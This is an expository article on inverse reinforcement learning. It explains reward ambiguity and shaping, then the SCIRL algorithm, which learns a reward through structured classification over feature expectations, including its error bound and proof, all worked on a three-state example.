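# Inverse reinforcement learning reduced to classification and regression

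## Expert decisions, rewards and classifiers

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that explains the decisions of an observed agent, the expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number attached to each step of a task, and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, illustrates the inverse problem with a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and an engineer who watches pilots fly a helicopter. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of driving. They wrote that they could drive competently but were not confident they could put exact weights on speed, following distance and lane changes.

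A reward is useful because it can still apply outside the situation in which the expert acted. One can optimise it again, for example, on a new road or with a different vehicle. Zeng and Garcia (2022) point out in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that without an accurate reward, nobody can predict the best policy under changed conditions.

In 2012 and 2013, a group at the French institutions Supélec and LORIA proposed two algorithms that use standard supervised learning to obtain a reward. SCIRL uses a classifier whose features are expected future features, and CSI uses a classifier followed by a regression. Both algorithms rely on the similarity between a classifier's scores and the long-run values in a decision problem.

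### Decision processes and values

The usual model of a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything relevant to the choice. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, points out that for a physical system this may include past sensor readings, so the agent can work out rates of change.

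A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of rewards from state s onwards, where a reward t steps away counts only γ^t of its face value. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite and favours rewards that come soon. Since the future from the next state is a problem of the same kind, the value satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · E[V(s′)],

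where E averages over the possible next states. The Q-function frees the first choice: the agent takes any action a now and follows π afterwards, so that

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)].

A policy is greedy with respect to a Q-function if, in every state, it picks the action with the highest Q-value. An optimal policy, one whose value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's, is greedy with respect to its own Q-function. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value under this function in each state is enough to act optimally, because the Q-values already include future rewards.

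The running example has three states, s1, s2 and s3, arranged in a line from left to right. The agent can move left or right, and transitions are deterministic. Moving left in s1 or right in s3 leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for either action in s3 and 0 elsewhere, and the expert always goes right.

In s3 the expert collects 1 and remains in s3, so V(s3) = 1 + 0.5 · V(s3), which gives 2. One step back the value is half of that, and two steps back a quarter. The Q-values for left follow from a single step in the wrong direction and a return to the expert's policy:

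| State | True reward | Value | Q(s, left) | Q(s, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| s2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| s3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Right has the higher Q-value in every row, so the expert is optimal.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose we now remove the reward column and keep the expert's moves. The task is to find a reward that makes "always right" optimal, but far too many rewards do. The simplest is zero everywhere, which gives every policy value zero and so makes the expert optimal along with all the others. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and added heuristics that favour rewards under which the expert stands out from other policies. More data does not remove it. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the reward stays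 undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Recent work, such as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), often studies the set of all rewards that fit, called the "feasible set". Constant rewards are still a problem there, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adds constraints and a deliberately poor baseline policy to steer away from them.

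Zero is an easy case to spot. Potential-based shaping yields fitting rewards that look perfectly reasonable. Take any function Φ of the state, the potential, and add to the reward of each step the potential of the current state minus the discounted potential of the next:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γΦ(s′).

Along any path the additions cancel in pairs. The first step contributes −γΦ(s′), the second contributes +γΦ(s′), and so on, until only the potential of the starting state remains. Each Q-value in state s therefore rises by Φ(s) for every action, so the ranking of the actions does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved a converse, that any other added term can change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the decision process. Their formula has the opposite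 sign, which makes no difference because Φ is arbitrary. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves optimal policies.

In the three-state example, let the potential be minus the value: −0.5, −1 and −2. The shaped reward for going right is then 0 in all three states, and for going left it is −0.25 in s1, −0.75 in s2 and −0.5 in s3. "Always right" is still optimal, but you can't tell from the shaped reward that s3 is the only state worth reaching.

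Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that differences in scale and shaping never change the optimal policy, so one can ignore them when only the policy matters. Other differences between rewards that fit the demonstrations do change it, perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reached, and examining the demonstrations cannot reveal those differences.

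### Two tests of a recovered reward

Because there are so many candidate rewards, success has to be defined, and Klein's thesis defines it in two ways. R̂ is the recovered reward, R_E is the expert's true reward, π_E is the expert's policy, π̂ is a policy that is optimal under R̂, and V(s; π, R) is the value of policy π in state s under reward R.

The first test is whether the expert is near-optimal under the recovered reward. It measures the average of

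V(s; π̂, R̂) − V(s; π_E, R̂),

which is never negative and which an analyst can estimate, because R̂ is known. The zero reward passes it perfectly.

The second test is whether optimising the recovered reward does well under the expert's true reward. It measures the average of

V(s; π_E, R_E) − V(s; π̂, R_E).

This is the quantity we care about. A policy that takes a different but equally good route loses nothing, whereas a count of disagreements with the expert would penalise it. The zero reward can fail badly on this test. Every policy is optimal under it, so a solver might return "always left", which under the true reward is worth 0, 0 and 1 in the three states, against the expert's 0.5, 1 and 2. However, the test requires R_E. Klein observes that on a real problem, one would have to solve the inverse problem to check whether one had solved it. Researchers can therefore run this second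 test only on tasks whose reward they wrote themselves.

Both averages also depend on how the states are weighted. Klein's default is the expert's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that the expert spends in each state. In the example the expert ends up in s3 and never leaves, so all the weight falls on s3 and the shortfall of "always left" is 1. With equal weight on the three states it is about 0.83. The difference is small here, but an average that ignores two of the three states cannot reflect mistakes made in them. Klein therefore suggests testing over a wider range of states than the expert visits, since a reward should generalise to unvisited states better than a copied policy does.

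A method can pass both tests and still have learned very little. If the expert always goes right, a reward of 1 for going right and 0 for going left in every state makes the expert optimal, and optimising it reproduces the expert exactly, but this reward only restates the expert's policy as numbers.

### Why earlier methods solved the decision problem repeatedly

To compare a candidate reward with a record of actions, one must first work out what behaviour the reward would produce. This requires solving a new decision problem for each candidate.

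Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is the classic case. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s) of known reward features, measured quantities such as whether the car has just hit another. For each policy they computed the feature expectation, the expected discounted sum of those features. Two policies with nearly equal feature expectations have nearly equal values under every reward of bounded weights, the unknown true one included, so it suffices to match the expert's. The loop goes as follows:

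1. Start from an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectation.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward with those weights.
5. Compute the feature expectation of the new policy, add the policy to the list and return to step 2.

Step 4 requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. The upper bound on the number of passes grows as k/((1−γ)²ε²), up to a logarithmic factor, where k is the number of features. The procedure outputs a set of policies, at least one of which performs about as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng say that it need not recover the expert's reward.

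Klein, reviewing the field, finds this structure in most of the later algorithms, which differ in how they measure the distance between feature expectations and how they update the weights. Zeng and Garcia describe the same nested structure, in which an inner loop finds the best policy and an outer loop adjusts the reward. Economists studying dynamic discrete choice have a related method, Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm of 1987. Kang proves that the standard model in that field is the same as a common model of inverse reinforcement learning.

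Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case the traditional algorithms need a number of interactions that grows like |A|^T, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the length of the task. With two actions, ten more steps multiply that number by about a thousand. They consider it backwards to solve the task from scratch in order to imitate an expert, since imitation ought to be easier. When Klein, Geist and colleagues introduced SCIRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, they knew of only two earlier algorithms that avoided solving the task repeatedly. One applied to a special class of decision processes, and the other needed trajectories from a policy other than the expert's.

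### Classifiers that score actions

Behaviour cloning learns the expert's policy directly, without recovering a reward, and so takes much less computation. Each state is an input and the expert's action is its label, so with a small number of actions the problem is ordinary multiclass classification. The classification error ε_C is the probability that the classifier's action differs from the expert's in a state the expert visits.

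Cloning works when the data cover the situations that matter. Klein cites a neural network that LeCun and colleagues trained to turn camera images into steering angles off-road. They had to gather close to a hundred thousand examples in varied terrain and light. In situations far from its examples, a cloned policy has neither an expert action to copy nor any representation of the expert's goal.

Most classifiers, though not decision trees, use a score function q(s, a) that assigns a number to each action in each state, and they predict the action with the highest score. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and training finds the weights w.

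One standard way to train them is the large-margin loss, which Klein takes from Taskar, Chatalbashev, Koller and Guestrin. For a recorded state s in which the expert chose action a_E, the loss is

max over a of [q(s, a) + l(s, a)] − q(s, a_E),

where the margin l(s, a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. The loss is zero when the expert's action outscores every alternative by at least 1, and positive otherwise. Training minimises the average loss over the recorded decisions plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. The margin has real work to do. Without it, a classifier that gave every action the same score would incur no loss at all, which is the zero reward over again.

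In the three-state example, scores of 1 for right and 0 for left in every state bring the loss to zero. The expert's true Q-values also predict every action correctly when used as scores, but their gaps of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5 fall short of the margin, giving losses of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplying the true reward by four widens the gaps to 1, 3 and 2 and removes the loss, so the margin fixes a scale that the expert's behaviour does not determine.

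### The two rules side by side

The classifier picks the action a with the highest score q(s, a), while an optimal expert picks the action with the highest Q-value Q(s, a). The French group's abstract *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* calls the first rule "curiously reminiscent" of the second, and the group's two algorithms build on this similarity. If a classifier predicts an optimal expert well, its scores rank the expert's action first, as the expert's Q-values do. One may then try treating the scores as Q-values and finding a reward that would produce them.

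The Bellman equation links the Q-values of different states. In the example, Q(s1, right) must equal the reward in s1 plus half the best Q-value in s2. Training imposes no such condition on the scores q, because the large-margin loss compares actions only within a single state. Adding 100 to both scores in s2 changes neither the predictions nor the loss, apart from the penalty on the weights. But if both Q-values in s2 rise by 100 and the other Q-values stay fixed, the Bellman equation holds only if both rewards in s2 also rise by 100 and the rewards for moving into s2 from s1 and from s3 each fall by 50.

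This freedom is equivalent to potential-based shaping. A number added to all the scores of a state acts as the potential Φ(s), and the expert's choices carry no information about it. Any reward derived from a classifier therefore depends on what else determines those numbers. In SCIRL, the choice of features determines them by building the expert's future into the scores before training begins. CSI uses the classifier's scores unchanged and accounts for the next state afterwards, when it computes the reward.

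## SCIRL: a classifier whose features are expected future features

Klein and colleagues built SCIRL (structured classification-based inverse reinforcement learning) from an ordinary linear classifier by changing only the features. SCIRL describes a state and an action by what the expert would encounter afterwards, rather than by what the agent can measure at that moment. With these features, the weights learned in training are also the weights of a reward.

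### From reward weights to classifier weights

Suppose the reward of a state is a weighted sum of measured features, R(s) = θ·φ(s). The expert's Q-function is an expected discounted sum of such rewards. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γ^t θ·φ(s_t)] = θ · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = θ·μ(s, a).

The vector μ(s, a) is the feature expectation of taking a in s and then following the expert. In a driving task with one feature for collisions and one for high speed, its two components would be the expected discounted number of collisions and the expected discounted time at high speed. Calculating μ does not require the reward, so one can do it before knowing anything about θ.

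If a linear classifier uses μ(s, a) as its features, its score is θ·μ(s, a), which is the expert's Q-function for the reward θ·φ(s). When training succeeds, the same weights therefore define a reward for which the expert's action has the highest Q-value in every recorded state.

This links the scores of different states, whereas a plain classifier lets them shift independently. Raising a score now requires changing θ, which also changes the scores of every other state from which the expert encounters the same features.

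Scoring actions with μ(s, a) limits what SCIRL can learn. The current state's features φ(s) appear in μ(s, a) for every action and cancel when the classifier compares actions, so only the next states matter. Two actions with the same transition probabilities therefore always get the same score, and SCIRL can't learn that the expert prefers one of them, though a plain classifier could. Klein and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the lowest achievable classification error depends on the features and on the estimate of μ, but they expect no practical problem if both are good.

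It also matters that φ describes states alone. In the thesis, Klein lets the reward features depend on the action as well. Suppose the only feature on the three-state line is 1 when the agent goes right and 0 when it goes left. With γ = 0.5, μ is 2 for right and 1 for left in every state. A weight of 1 then separates the actions by the full margin, and the recovered reward is 1 for going right, which only restates the expert's policy. State features prevent this because they can reward an action only through the states it leads to.

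### Training the classifier

The algorithm takes the expert's decisions (s_i, a_i), i = 1 to N, and an estimate μ̂ of the feature expectation.

1. Compute μ̂(s_i, a) for every recorded state and every action, including the actions the expert did not take.
2. Train a linear classifier on the recorded decisions, with θ·μ̂(s, a) as its score.
3. Output the reward R̂(s) = θ·φ(s).

Any linear classifier that picks the highest-scoring action will do for step 2. The decisions need not form complete trajectories, as Klein, Piot and colleagues (2012) pointed out in an earlier workshop paper, *Structured Classification for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For their own implementation the group chose the large-margin loss, which turns training into the minimisation of

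J(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i { max over a of [θ·μ̂(s_i, a) + l(s_i, a)] − θ·μ̂(s_i, a_i) } + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

with the same margin l and weight penalty as for a plain classifier. The maximum puts kinks in J, and at a kink there is no unique gradient. A subgradient, the slope of any line or plane that touches the function there without rising above it, serves instead. Let a_i* be the action that attains the maximum in state s_i. A subgradient of J is

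g = (1/N) Σ_i [μ̂(s_i, a_i*) − μ̂(s_i, a_i)] + λθ,

and each training step replaces θ by θ − αg for a small step size α. The weights thus move towards the features that the expert's action brings in greater quantity than its strongest rival. A state where the expert's action already wins by the full margin contributes nothing.

### The three-state line

Each state has its own indicator feature, with φ(s1) = (1, 0, 0), φ(s2) = (0, 1, 0) and φ(s3) = (0, 0, 1), so the weights θ1, θ2 and θ3 are the rewards of the three states. An expert in s3 stays there, so μ(s3, right) = (0, 0, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = (0, 0, 2). Moving right from s2 leads to s3, so μ(s2, right) is the feature of s2 plus μ(s3, right) discounted by 0.5, which gives (0, 1, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 0, 2) = (0, 1, 1). The other entries are calculated in the same way.

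| State | μ(s, left) | μ(s, right) | Score of right minus score of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | (1.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.5θ1 + 0.25θ2 + 0.25θ3 |
| s2 | (0.5, 1.25, 0.25) | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5θ1 − 0.25θ2 + 0.75θ3 |
| s3 | (0, 0.5, 1.5) | (0, 0, 2) | −0.5θ2 + 0.5θ3 |

The classifier reproduces the expert when all three differences are positive. The true reward (0, 0, 1) gives differences of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5. The reward (0, 0.9, 1) gives 0.475, 0.525 and 0.05, which are also all positive. The expert's moves are therefore the same whether s2 has no reward or almost as much as s3.

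Still, they exclude many rewards. The difference for s2 is the sum of the other two, so only two conditions remain: θ3 must exceed θ2, and the average of θ2 and θ3 must exceed θ1. Together they make s3 the most rewarding state but don't determine the order of s1 and s2. Potential-based shaping adds almost no ambiguity, because a shaping term depends on the action through the next state, and a reward defined only on states cannot depend on the action. On this line, only a constant potential is possible, and it adds the same amount to every state's reward.

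The rule "go right" does not include the fact that s3 is the best state. If someone opens a door so that moving left from s1 leads straight to s3, the agent goes through it under every reward that meets the two conditions, while the classifier trained on the old line keeps going right. Under other changes, the candidate rewards lead to different behavior. Suppose the agent may also stand still and each move subtracts 0.2 from the reward. From s2, moving on is worth 0.8 under (0, 0, 1), and staying is worth 0. Under (0, 0.9, 1), moving is worth 1.7 and staying 1.8, so the agent never reaches s3.

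Starting from zero weights, a single subgradient step of size 1 over the three states gives (−1/3, −1/6, 1/2), which already ranks right above left everywhere. If the three states are equally common in the data and λ is at most 1/8, the minimum of J lies at (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3), where right outscores left by 1, 2 and 1 in the three states. Adding 4/3 to each reward and dividing by 3 turns this into (0, 1/3, 1), which induces the same behaviour on the line. SCIRL therefore correctly gives s3 the highest reward, but it gives s2 a third of that reward when the true figure is zero. The demonstrations don't require this extra reward, since four times the true reward also removes the margin loss. But the squared weights of that solution sum to 16 instead of about 4.7, so its penalty is larger.

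### Estimating the feature expectation

Each component of μ is itself a Q-function, the one that the expert's policy has when the reward is that single feature. Any method for evaluating a fixed policy can therefore estimate μ, and the choice depends on the data. If we know the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state, the exact answer for action a is Φ + γP_a(I − γP_E)⁻¹Φ, where the rows of Φ are the feature vectors of the states, P_a is the transition matrix of action a and P_E is that of the expert's policy. The inversion takes a lot of computation, but we need only one for all features. If we have a simulator that can start in any recorded state, and can run the expert's policy in it, we can take action a, follow that policy from then on, add up the discounted features and average over K runs. The classifier needs μ̂ only in the N recorded states, so this takes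 K·N·|A| runs, or 20,000 for ten runs, 400 states and five actions. Without a simulator, the group's own method LSTD-μ, which adapts least-squares temporal differences, can estimate μ from a fixed batch of non-expert transitions and the action the expert would take in each next state.

LSTD-μ approximates each component of μ by a weighted sum of basis functions ψ(s, a), using the Bellman equation for features, μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γE[μ(s′, π_E(s′))]. The matrix Ψ contains the basis functions of the recorded state-action pairs, Ψ′ contains those of the next states paired with the expert's actions, and Φ contains the reward features of the recorded states. The weights are then (Ψᵀ(Ψ − γΨ′))⁻¹ΨᵀΦ. The batch can come from a random policy or from an expert who occasionally deviates on purpose. If it contains only the expert's usual behavior, LSTD-μ can estimate μ only for the actions the expert took,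 and a shortcut is needed for the other actions.

Klein tested how much data this estimation needs by running two versions of Abbeel and Ng's loop on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a moving cart must keep upright. One version used LSTD-μ, and the other used near-exact feature expectations from simulated runs. Both solved the decision problem from the same batch of random transitions. Over 100 repetitions, the two versions improved similarly as the batch grew. A batch large enough to find a good policy was also large enough to estimate μ. The result comes from one small task, but it supports the group's reason for expecting SCIRL to need less data than methods that optimise a policy at every pass.

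### The bound on the expert's shortfall

Klein and colleagues prove a guarantee for the first of the two tests of a recovered reward, whether the expert is near-optimal under it. Write V* for the optimal value under R̂, V_E for the expert's value under R̂, and ρ_E for the expert's stationary distribution, from which the theorem assumes that the recorded states come. Then

0 ≤ E[V*(s) − V_E(s)] ≤ C_f/(1−γ) · ( ε̄_Q + 2γ ε_C ‖R̂‖∞/(1−γ) ),

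where the expectation is over states s from ρ_E.

Here ε_C is the classification error over ρ_E, and ‖R̂‖∞ is the largest absolute reward in any state. Multiplying θ by a positive number scales both sides of the bound by the same factor, so shrinking the reward does not improve the bound.

The term ε̄_Q measures the effect of a poor estimate of μ. The score of action a in state s is off by ε_Q(s, a) = θ·(μ̂(s, a) − μ(s, a)), and ε̄_Q is the largest of these errors in a state minus the smallest, averaged over ρ_E. An error that is the same for all actions cancels, since it cannot change their ranking. The term includes errors for actions the expert never takes, for which data are scarcest, and Klein calls it the least controllable part of the bound.

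The concentration coefficient is C_f = (1−γ) Σ γ^t c(t). To define c(t), an agent starts from the expert's distribution and follows a sequence of t policies. For each state, the agent's probability of being there is divided by the expert's long-run share of time there, and c(t) is the largest such ratio over all states and all sequences. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, used coefficients of this kind to bound errors in a different algorithm. If the expert's distribution is uniform over n states, C_f lies between 1 and n, and it reaches n when some policy can move all the probability into one state.

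Even with C_f = 1 and a perfect estimate of μ, the bound is useful only if the classification error is very small when γ is close to 1. Values lie between −‖R̂‖∞/(1−γ) and ‖R̂‖∞/(1−γ), so no shortfall can exceed 2‖R̂‖∞/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, a classification error of 1% gives a bound of 1.8‖R̂‖∞, well below this trivial limit of 20‖R̂‖∞. At γ = 0.99, the same error gives a bound of 198‖R̂‖∞, barely below the trivial limit of 200‖R̂‖∞.

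### The proof

The proof first reduces a question about whole policies to one about single decisions. Define the Bellman residual of the expert in state s as

B(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − Q(s, π_E(s)),

with Q the expert's Q-function under R̂. It is the most one could gain by deviating from the expert for a single step. Let P* be the transition matrix of an optimal policy for R̂. An optimal agent and the expert differ in value now because of a one-step gain, which is at most B, and because of the difference that remains afterwards. In vector form,

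V* − V_E ≤ γP*(V* − V_E) + B.

Moving the first term to the left gives (I − γP*)(V* − V_E) ≤ B. The inverse of I − γP* is the sum of the matrices γ^t(P*)^t, which has no negative entries, so a lemma from Munos allows one to multiply both sides by it. The shortfall is therefore at most the discounted sum of the residuals along the optimal path.

The optimal path may run through states where the expert spends little time, and here C_f enters. After t steps of the optimal policy, the chance of being in a state is at most c(t) times the expert's share of time there. Averaging over ρ_E and summing over t gives

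E[V* − V_E] ≤ C_f/(1−γ) · E[B].

It remains to bound the average residual. Let π_C(s) be the classifier's action and insert it between the best action and the expert's:

B(s) = [max over a of Q(s, a) − Q(s, π_C(s))] + [Q(s, π_C(s)) − Q(s, π_E(s))].

The left bracket comes only from estimation error. The classifier picks the action with the highest estimated score, and each estimated score equals the true Q-value plus ε_Q. It can pick a worse action only if the errors for the two actions differ by at least the difference in their true Q-values. The bracket is therefore at most the largest error minus the smallest, which averages to ε̄_Q.

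The right bracket is zero wherever the classifier agrees with the expert. Where they disagree, the reward of the current state cancels because it does not depend on the action, leaving only the discounted values of the next states. Before discounting, each value is at most ‖R̂‖∞/(1−γ) in absolute value, so the bracket is at most 2γ‖R̂‖∞/(1−γ). The classifier disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε_C of the expert's states, and multiplying this bound by ε_C gives the last term of the theorem.

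When μ̂ is exact, the left bracket vanishes, and a classification mistake is a state where another action is at least as good under R̂ as the expert's. In that case, the prediction errors that ε_C counts are also the states where the recovered reward fails to single out the expert's action.

### Zero rewards and tied scores

The zero reward satisfies the theorem trivially. Klein and colleagues argue that the classifier would rarely return it. With θ = 0, all scores are equal, so the classifier chooses at random and its error is (|A| − 1)/|A|, which is one half when there are two actions.

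This argument depends on how the classifier breaks ties. With θ = 0, a classifier that breaks them in favour of "right" would make no errors on the three-state line. The large-margin objective gives a better argument against θ = 0, because it assigns a loss of 1 to every tied state. With two actions, θ = 0 minimises J only if the average difference in μ between the expert's action and the alternative is zero. On the line, that average is (−1/3, −1/6, 1/2), so training moves θ away from zero immediately. If the only feature were a constant, θ would stay at zero, because every action would have the same feature expectation and no weight could separate them.

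Ties also affect the corollary, in which Klein and colleagues state that, with the true μ and zero classification error, the expert's policy is the unique optimal policy for the recovered reward. The proof in the thesis argues that an optimal policy picks the highest-scoring action and therefore the classifier's action, which assumes that only one action has the highest score. If θ = 0 and ties happen to be broken in favour of the expert's actions, the classification error is zero but every policy is optimal. The conclusion holds if the expert's action outscores every other by a strictly positive amount in every state. Any departure from the expert's policy then loses value in the state where it occurs, and nothing later makes up for it. A solver that optimises R̂ on the same dynamics must therefore return the expert's policy, so that policy also passes the second test.

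### States the expert never visits

"In every state" is a stronger condition than ε_C = 0, which covers only states where the expert spends a positive share of its time. On the three-state line, ρ_E puts all its weight on s3, but another policy can step left into s2, where the expert's share is zero. This makes the ratio c(1) infinite, so C_f is infinite too.

With θ = (5, 0, 1), right outscores left by 0.5 in s3, so ε_C is 0, and μ is exact. But the reward in s1 is 5 at every step. From s3, the expert's policy has value 2, while going back to s1 and staying there has value 3.5. The expert therefore falls short by 1.5 even though both error terms are zero. A large-margin classifier trained on s3 alone, with a small penalty, would do better and return (0, −1, 1). Even then, the expert's policy is not the unique optimum, because staying in s1 forever is worth as much as going right.

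A real recording that starts in s1 would include s1 and s2 once each, and those two decisions rule out (5, 0, 1). The theorem gives those decisions no weight, however long the recording is.

If each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1, the expert repeatedly slips back from s3, and the long-run shares of its time in s1, s2 and s3 become 1/91, 9/91 and 81/91. C_f falls from infinity to about 22, and the worst case is a policy that always goes left. If the probability of a slip is only 0.01, the expert spends less time in s1 and s2, and C_f is about 2,460. Munos's result for a similar but longer chain, with a uniform reference distribution, keeps the coefficient below 2 at γ = 0.5 for any number of states. The values here are large because the expert spends most of its time in s3.

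The bound can still be useful when C_f is large, because C_f multiplies ε_C, which may be tiny. If μ is exact and the classifier errs only in s1, the bound is about 0.95‖R̂‖∞ with 10% slips and 0.99‖R̂‖∞ with 1% slips, while the trivial limit is 4‖R̂‖∞. Confirming that ε_C is so small is harder when slips are rarer, because the expert visits s1 on average once in 91 steps with 10% slips and once in 9,901 with 1% slips.

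Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, restate the theorem with a smaller coefficient while comparing it with a bound for plain classification. Their version of c(t) follows only the optimal policy for the recovered reward, which is all the proof requires. If that policy is the expert's own, the coefficient is 1, but checking this requires solving the recovered decision problem, which SCIRL is designed to avoid. They also assume that under the expert's policy every state can be reached from every other. In a finite problem this gives each state a positive share and keeps the coefficient finite. Of the two line examples, only the one with slips meets this assumption.

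### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) had already used the same large-margin loss to learn rewards in *Maximum Margin Planning*. They wanted outdoor robots to plan routes as a human would draw them. Each training input is an entire decision problem, such as a map with features for every cell, and its label is the demonstrated path or policy. Training looks for weights under which the demonstrated path scores higher than every other path, by a margin that grows with how much the two paths differ.

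The objective has the same form as J, but the maximum is over complete policies rather than the few actions available in one state. Finding it means solving the decision problem under the current weights, with a bonus for straying from the demonstration, so each subgradient step requires solving every training problem once. Ratliff and colleagues did this with A*, a fast search algorithm for shortest paths. Their method learned to follow roads from one example path on a satellite image, and to keep to the trees from another. They also trained a classifier to predict the next cell from local features and the direction of the goal. It predicted the correct cell about 70 to 85% of the time, but its routes matched the demonstrations poorly.

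SCIRL compares the expert only with an agent who deviates for one step and then returns to the expert's policy. In principle this is enough, because if no such deviation improves on the expert in any state, no complete policy can either. But SCIRL makes the comparison only in recorded states, which is why it failed to rule out (5, 0, 1) when the data covered s3 alone. Maximum margin planning would have ruled it out, because a planner starting from s3 finds the walk back to s1 and its value of 3.5. The planner needs a model of where each action leads, including places the expert never went, and it has to run again at every step of training.

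## SCIRL with expert trajectories only: highway driving and mountain car

Often the only available data are recordings of the expert, which contain no information about where other actions lead. SCIRL still needs an estimate of μ(s, a) for those actions.

*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) shows precisely how this gap limits the rewards that can be inferred. Here, a reward is "certain to fit" if it makes the expert optimal whatever the untried actions turn out to do. With data from a deterministic expert alone, no reward that is certain to fit can give an untried action a higher immediate reward than the expert's action in the same state, because the untried action might lead to the same next states and would then be the better choice. According to the paper, this brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behaviour cloning. The limit no longer applies to an untried action once we know where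 it leads, provided it leads somewhere different from the expert's action.

The problem is worse for rewards that depend only on the state. In the three-state example, the recorded moves all go right, so they don't rule out that going left in s1 leads straight to s3. If it does, the expert is taking the slow route and the true reward (0, 0, 1) doesn't fit its behavior. Any reward that makes s3 attractive therefore requires an assumption about what "left" does.

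### A wrong action as one lost step

Klein and colleagues assume that a wrong action only delays the expert by one time step:

μ(s, a) = γ · μ(s, a_E) for every action a other than the expert's action a_E.

In the thesis, Klein explains the idea using the example of a driving-school car with two sets of controls. An expert is driving, and a prankster in the passenger seat briefly pushes the steering wheel or touches a pedal. The expert corrects this at once and drives on as before, so the nudge has only a brief effect.

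For the expert's own actions, the simplest estimate adds up the discounted features along the recorded trajectory, from the current state to the end:

μ̂(s_i, a_i) = φ(s_i) + γφ(s_{i+1}) + γ²φ(s_{i+2}) + …

SCIRL then needs no model, simulator or non-expert transitions. The estimate relies on a single run, so it is noisy when transitions are random, and Klein recommends it for nearly deterministic tasks. It also gets worse towards the end of a recording, where fewer steps remain to sum. With γ = 0.9, the discount weights sum to 10 over an endless trajectory but to only 2.71 over the last three recorded steps.

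Klein warns against using the shortcut in systems where a small deviation causes an irreversible failure. The expert can correct the passenger's nudge on an open road, but not at the edge of a cliff. The theorem on the expert's shortfall does not cover the shortcut, so whoever sets up the problem has to watch for this risk.

The shortcut can be wrong even when a mistake delays the agent by exactly one step. For going left in s1 on the three-state line, the exact feature expectation is (1.5, 0.25, 0.25), while the shortcut gives 0.5 · (1, 0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The missing 1 is the feature of s1, where the agent is during the lost step, whereas Klein and colleagues place that step in a virtual state with no features.

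*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) notes that SCIRL applies only to agents with a deterministic policy. If an expert sometimes goes left and sometimes right in the same state, the shortcut treats each action as a delayed version of the other.

### What the shortcut does to training

The derivation that follows is not from Klein and colleagues, although it starts from their large-margin objective J. Write m_i for the discounted feature sum μ̂(s_i, a_i). The expert's action scores θ·m_i, and every other action scores γθ·m_i plus a margin of 1. The loss for state s_i is the larger of these two numbers minus θ·m_i, which is

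max(0, 1 − (1−γ) θ·m_i).

If the features describe states alone, m_i depends only on the sequence of states, so changing every action label would not change the reward. The expert's choices matter only because they determined which states came next.

Classification accuracy also becomes uninformative. The expert's action scores higher than the other actions whenever θ·m_i is positive, because γ is less than 1. A reward of 1 in every state therefore predicts every recorded action correctly, even though every policy is optimal under it. With exact feature expectations, a constant reward would give all actions the same score.

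The choice among these rewards thus falls to the margin and the penalty on large weights. Setting the subgradient of J to zero gives

θ = (1−γ)/(λN) · Σ α_i m_i,

where α_i is 1 if the loss in s_i is positive, 0 if the expert's action wins by more than the margin, and somewhere in between if it wins by exactly the margin. The weights are therefore a non-negative combination of the expert's discounted feature sums. If each state has its own indicator feature, the sums contain no negative numbers, so no state can receive a negative weight. States the expert never visited get exactly zero.

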